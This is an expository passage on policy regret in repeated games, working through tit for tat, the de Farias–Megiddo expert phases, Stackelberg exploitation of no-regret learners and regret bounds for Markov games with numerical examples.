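In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by defecting, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

Suppose the gambler plays this game for T rounds, with cooperating and defecting as the two arms. The partner plays *tit for tat*, cooperating in round 1 and copying the gambler's previous move in every later round. Like the casino that charges for changing arms, this partner remembers only the gambler's last pick.

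| Gambler's previous move | Payoff from cooperating now | Payoff from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (or no move yet) | 3 | 5 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs are rewards, so regret is the rival's total minus the gambler's. Dividing the payoffs by 5 would put them in the usual range from 0 to 1.

A gambler who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating would have earned less against each of the partner's actual moves, so the ordinary regret is 0. A gambler who always cooperates earns 3 per round, but defecting would have earned 5 per round against the same moves, so the ordinary regret is 2 per round. The table gives totals for 100,000 rounds.

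| Play | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100,004 | 0 | 199,996 |
| Always cooperate | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 250,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Defecting is the better arm in every possible game, so expected regret and pseudo-regret are equal here. Both favour the play that earns least.

In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003), de Farias and Megiddo used tit for tat to criticise regret minimisation. They argued that minimising regret makes sense only if the other player's choices do not depend on one's own.

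### Why no gambler can keep both regrets low

The gambler's payoff in each round is 1, plus 4 if the partner cooperates. If the gambler cooperates, the payoff falls by 2 when the partner cooperates (from 5 to 3) and by 1 when the partner defects (from 1 to 0).

Let N be the number of rounds in which the gambler cooperates, and R the sum of the costs. R is exactly the ordinary regret, because it is what the gambler gave up by not defecting against the partner's actual moves. The partner cooperates in round 1 and after each cooperation by the gambler, so in at most N + 1 rounds. The gambler's total payoff is therefore at most

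$$T + 4(N+1) - R \;\le\; T + 4 + 3R,$$

since every cooperation costs at least 1 and so N ≤ R. Always cooperating would have earned 3T. If P is the policy regret, then

$$3R + P \ge 2T - 4.$$

A gambler with sublinear ordinary regret can cooperate only rarely, so its average payoff falls towards 1. Over 100,000 rounds, at least one of the two regrets must be 49,999 or more. Alternating between defecting and cooperating keeps the larger regret within 1 of this minimum.

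Exp3's guarantee therefore limits its payoff here. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, its pseudo-regret is at most 527 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 2,630 in these payoffs. Its total payoff then averages at most about 107,900, or 1.08 per round. Exp3 with mini-batching, whose bound applies to policy regret, earns at least 2.5 per round, but its ordinary regret must be above 51,000.

### Following one plan for longer and longer

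De Farias and Megiddo proposed a related remedy nine years before mini-batching. Their gambler chooses among *experts*, which are rules for playing the game, such as "always cooperate". The strategy runs in phases. Every expert's average payoff starts at 0, and phase i goes as follows.

1. With probability 1/i, choose an expert uniformly at random. Otherwise, choose the expert with the highest average payoff so far.
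2. If this is the n-th time the gambler has chosen that expert, follow it for n rounds.
3. Add the payoffs from those n rounds to that expert's average.

The gambler judges an expert only by the average payoff earned while following that expert. After a long phase of defecting, this average also includes the low payoffs that follow the initial payoff of 5.

Short phases are still misleading against tit for tat. The first round of cooperation after a defection earns 0, and the first defection after cooperation earns 5. Longer phases make this first round matter less. If the two experts alternated phases, starting with defection, their averages would develop like this:

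| Phases of each expert | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 1.08 |

The real strategy doesn't alternate, and it can be slow to switch to cooperation. If it defects in the first phase, it usually keeps defecting until it has tried cooperation three times at random. These trials become rarer as the phases grow longer. By a rough calculation, half of such games take more than about 50,000 rounds to reach the third trial.

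De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first is that, against any opponent, the gambler's long-run average payoff is, with probability 1, at least as high as each expert's average over the rounds when the gambler followed that expert. This guarantee is limited, since an expert can have a low average just because the opponent was still punishing earlier moves.

The second guarantee requires a *flexible* opponent. For each expert e there must be a fixed value $\mu_e$ such that, after any history, following e for the next s rounds gives an average payoff close to $\mu_e$:

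$$\mathbb{E}\left|\,\text{average payoff over the } s \text{ rounds} - \mu_e\right| \le \frac{c}{s^{\tau}},$$

for some constants c and τ > 1/4. The gambler's long-run average payoff is then at least the largest $\mu_e$, with probability 1. Tit for tat is flexible with respect to the two constant experts. Cooperating for s rounds gives an average within 3/s of 3, and defecting gives one within 4/s of 1. The gambler's average payoff therefore rises to 3 in the long run.

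A partner who responds to one defection by defecting forever is not flexible, because the value of cooperating depends on whether the gambler has ever defected. De Farias and Megiddo give a similar example. The opponent tosses coins for the first s rounds of a guessing game, and afterwards lets the gambler win every round only if the gambler's first s moves matched a secret sequence. With s = 10, a gambler who doesn't know the sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of playing it, and gets only one attempt.

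Whether an opponent is flexible also depends on the experts. Suppose one of the gambler's experts also plays tit for tat. If both players have just cooperated, they keep earning 3 each. If both have just defected, they keep earning 1 each. If only one has just defected, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. This expert therefore has no single value $\mu_e$, and the second guarantee does not apply to it, even though the partner is the same.

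Arora and colleagues find the 2006 version of this work hard to compare with their own results, because it replaces regret with a different criterion and relies on the re-estimation assumption mentioned earlier. The 2003 guarantees also hold only in the limit, so they don't cover a game of 100,000 rounds.

The two approaches also cover different opponents. Mini-batching works against an oblivious opponent, which has no memory, even if its payoffs alternate between high and low in ever longer blocks. Such an opponent is not flexible, because no arm has a stable value. An opponent that looks at the whole history may still be flexible if old moves gradually lose their influence.

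### When both sides learn

A partner may also be learning, instead of following a fixed rule like tit for tat. If both players run Exp3 for 100,000 rounds, each has an ordinary regret of at most about 2,630. Each time a player cooperates, that player's regret grows by at least 1, so on average neither cooperates in more than about 2,630 rounds, and both earn about 1 per round.

Yet neither player has large policy regret. If one player had always cooperated, the other's Exp3 would still have learned to defect, and the cooperator would have earned at most about 7,900 in total. A similar calculation shows that each player's policy regret is at most about 13,200, or 0.13 per round. Both could have earned 3 per round, but neither could have achieved this alone by choosing a different fixed move.

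Arora, Dinitz and colleagues obtain their result for stable opponents by measuring how far the opponent's play can shift. Let S be the total change in the opponent's probabilities over the game if one replaced the gambler's last m moves before each round. The gambler's policy regret, measured with the same replacement, is then at most its ordinary regret plus S times a constant that depends on the payoffs. If the opponent runs Exp3, each update shifts its probabilities by about $1/\sqrt T$ on average, so S is of order $m\sqrt T$. Under tit for tat, a single different move changes the probability of cooperation from 1 to 0. S can then be proportional to T, in which case the bound does not guarantee sublinear policy regret.

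They also ask where play settles if both sides have low policy regret. When players have low ordinary regret, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching to a fixed move while the others carry on as before. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both players always defect, because a player gains at least 1 by defecting in any round where they would have cooperated.

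A *policy equilibrium* takes into account how the other player reacts when one player switches moves. In the simplest version, each player chooses their next move by applying a rule to the other's last move. A probability distribution over pairs of rules determines how play moves from one round to the next, and therefore which long-run frequencies are possible. The distribution is a policy equilibrium if, for at least one set of long-run frequencies, neither player would earn more by switching to a fixed move, given how the other player's rule would respond.

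If both players use tit for tat, they can cooperate forever and earn 3 each per round. A player who switched to constant defection would soon face constant defection and earn 1, so this pair of rules is a policy equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, since a defector would earn 5 if the other player did not react. The same two rules can also lead to endless mutual defection, where a player who switched to cooperation would earn 3. The pair still qualifies as a policy equilibrium because the definition requires only one outcome in which neither player gains by switching.

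Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that if both players have sublinear policy regret, their play converges to the set of policy equilibria. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but not the other way round. Low policy regret therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. The two Exp3 players, who both defect, also reach a policy equilibrium.

### How an opponent can exploit a no-regret gambler

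An opponent with its own interests may do better by exploiting the gambler's learning than by trying to learn too. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, examine how much such an opponent can earn against a gambler with sublinear ordinary regret.

Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, which is the most the opponent can earn in a single round if it first announces a mixture of moves and the gambler then gives the best reply, breaking ties in the opponent's favour. In the following game, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the gambler's.

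| | Gambler plays Left | Gambler plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Opponent plays Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is better for the opponent whatever the gambler does, and the gambler's best reply to Top is Left. In a single round without an announcement, the opponent should therefore earn 2 and the gambler 1. If the opponent announces that it will play Top and Bottom with probability 1/2 each, the gambler is indifferent between Left and Right. If the gambler then plays Right, the opponent earns 3.5 on average, which is the Stackelberg value.

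In the repeated game, the opponent doesn't need to announce its mixture, because the gambler learns it from its own payoffs. Suppose the opponent plays Top with probability 0.45 in every round. Right then pays the gambler 0.55 on average and Left pays 0.45, so each round on Left adds 0.1 to the pseudo-regret. If the gambler runs Exp3 for 100,000 rounds, its pseudo-regret is at most 527, so it plays Left in at most about 5,270 rounds on average. The opponent earns 3.45 per round when the gambler plays Right and 1.45 when it plays Left, so the opponent averages at least 3.34 per round, far above 2, while the gambler gets about 0.55 instead of 1.

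Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round, whichever no-regret strategy the gambler uses. Their proof assumes that, for each of the gambler's arms, no mixture of the other arms does at least as well against every move by the opponent. The opponent can then adjust its own mixture slightly to make the reply it wants strictly better for the gambler than any other.

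*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the benchmark to gamblers whose payoffs depend on private information. Under mild conditions, the opponent can secure it by repeating its Stackelberg mixture in every round. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample showing that this result can fail with two or more learners. In that setting, the Stackelberg value assumes that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which low regret does not guarantee. The opponent can still secure a different benchmark, in which the learners' replies may be correlated.

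Policy regret doesn't reveal this exploitation either. The opponent in the example plays the same mixture whatever the gambler does, so policy regret and pseudo-regret are equal, and both are small. The gambler would benefit from a reputation for always playing Left, since a self-interested opponent would then prefer Top. But policy regret takes the opponent's strategy as given, and this strategy never reacts.

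### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues show that the opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the gambler has only two arms. With three arms, the opponent sometimes can if the gambler's strategy is *mean-based*, meaning that it rarely plays an arm whose total reward so far is clearly lower than another's. Common variants of Exp3 are mean-based.

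The following game shows how this can happen. Each cell again gives the opponent's payoff first.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays Up** | 0.5, 0.55 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Opponent plays Down** | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 |

The opponent would most like to play Down while the gambler plays arm 3. But the gambler's best reply to Down is arm 2, so an opponent that announces its mixture must play Up at least half the time to make arm 3 a best reply. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.5.

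Now suppose the opponent plays Up for the first 50,000 rounds and Down for the next 50,000. Except for short periods when two arms are nearly level, a mean-based gambler does the following.

| Rounds | Opponent's move | Arm with the highest total | Opponent's payoff per round | Gambler's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50,000 | Up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 50,001 to 55,000 | Down | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
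| 55,001 to 100,000 | Down | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Arm 2 yields 1 in every round of the second half, but it earned nothing in the first half and catches up with arm 3 only in the last round. The opponent earns 72,500, compared with 50,000 at the Stackelberg value. The gambler earns 50,000, as much as arms 2 and 3 would each have earned over the whole game, so its regret is 0. Policy regret is also 0, because the opponent fixed its moves in advance.

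*Swap regret* does detect the problem. It measures how much the gambler would have gained by replacing each arm, every time it played that arm, with another arm of its choice. Here, replacing arm 3 with arm 2 would have gained 0.5 in each of the last 45,000 rounds, or 22,500 in total. Deng and colleagues prove that a gambler with sublinear swap regret limits the opponent to the Stackelberg value per round, even if the opponent reacts to the gambler's picks.

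This also explains why sublinear ordinary regret guarantees sublinear swap regret when there are only two arms. The gambler can replace arm 1 with arm 2, arm 2 with arm 1, or make both changes at once. The first change gains the ordinary regret against arm 2, and the second gains the ordinary regret against arm 1. Making both changes gains the sum of these two regrets, which is also sublinear.

### Games in which the situation changes

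The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoff table in every round, but in a *Markov game* the moves also change the state of the game, which affects later payoffs. For example, a government that sets taxes changes both what citizens do next and the economy they do it in.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora study such games in T episodes of H steps each. Before each episode the gambler chooses a *policy*, which specifies an action for every state and step. The opponent responds with its own policy, which may depend on the gambler's current and earlier policies. The benchmark for policy regret is now the best single policy, used in every episode.

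Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to keep policy regret low. If the opponent's response rule can change from one episode to the next, even an oblivious opponent can force a policy regret that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. If the rule stays the same, the gambler could treat each policy as one arm of a bandit, but there are far too many policies. A actions and S states give $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies, or about a million for two actions, five states and four steps. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that some opponents force a regret that grows with this number until it reaches order T.

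They therefore also assume that the opponent is *consistent*, meaning that it responds similarly to similar sequences of policies. What the gambler learns from one policy then helps it predict the response to others. If the opponent has B actions and reacts only to the current policy, their strategy has a policy regret of at most order

$$H^3S^2AB + \sqrt{H^5SA^2BT},$$

up to logarithms. With two actions on each side, five states and four steps, the second term is about $202\sqrt T$, compared with $4{,}096\sqrt T$ for treating each policy as an arm, ignoring constants. With ten states the figures are about $286\sqrt T$ and 4.2 million times $\sqrt T$.

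For longer memories, the regret is still of order $\sqrt T$, but it also depends on how likely the gambler is to reach the rarest states. These rates are better than the $T^{2/3}$ rate for bandits with short memories because the response rule stays fixed, as it does in tallying bandits.

In the same setting, the gambler can instead be the leader in the Stackelberg game. If the opponent always best-responds to the gambler's current policy, the benchmark in policy regret is the gambler's Stackelberg value. A gambler with low policy regret therefore learns to play as the leader, but one with low ordinary regret can end up as the follower.

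In 2025, Nguyen-Tang and Arora added guarantees for function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable parameters replaces a separate entry for every state. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, from June 2026, covers games in which neither side sees the state directly, only signals about it. It makes three assumptions:

- The opponent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the gambler's last m policies.
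- A small change in how the gambler's policies look from the opponent's side causes only a small change in its response.
- A few consecutive signals are enough to reveal differences in how the game works.

The second assumption excludes a partner who cooperates only if the gambler's policy cooperates with probability at least 0.9, because lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.89 would reverse the partner's response. It can also exclude an opponent that always plays an exact best reply. In the game with Top and Bottom, for example, the best reply jumps from Right to Left as the probability of Top passes 1/2.

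The strategy resembles that of de Farias and Megiddo in keeping one policy for a long stretch. It chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable model still compatible with the data. It then keeps that policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and more episodes, but stops early if new data contradict the model. Its policy regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{\beta\, d\, T} + mH\ln T,$$

up to logarithms, where d measures how hard the game and the opponent's rule are to learn, and β how much uncertainty the estimates leave. The second term is small because the gambler changes policy rarely, so it seldom has to wait for the opponent's response to settle. No strategy can improve on order $\sqrt{dT}$, even when the signals reveal the state and the opponent does not react at all.

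*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) applies policy regret to language agents that learn from their own notes and past results. It compares an agent with alternative procedures that each build up their own history from the start, and gives conditions under which the agent's average excess loss tends to zero.
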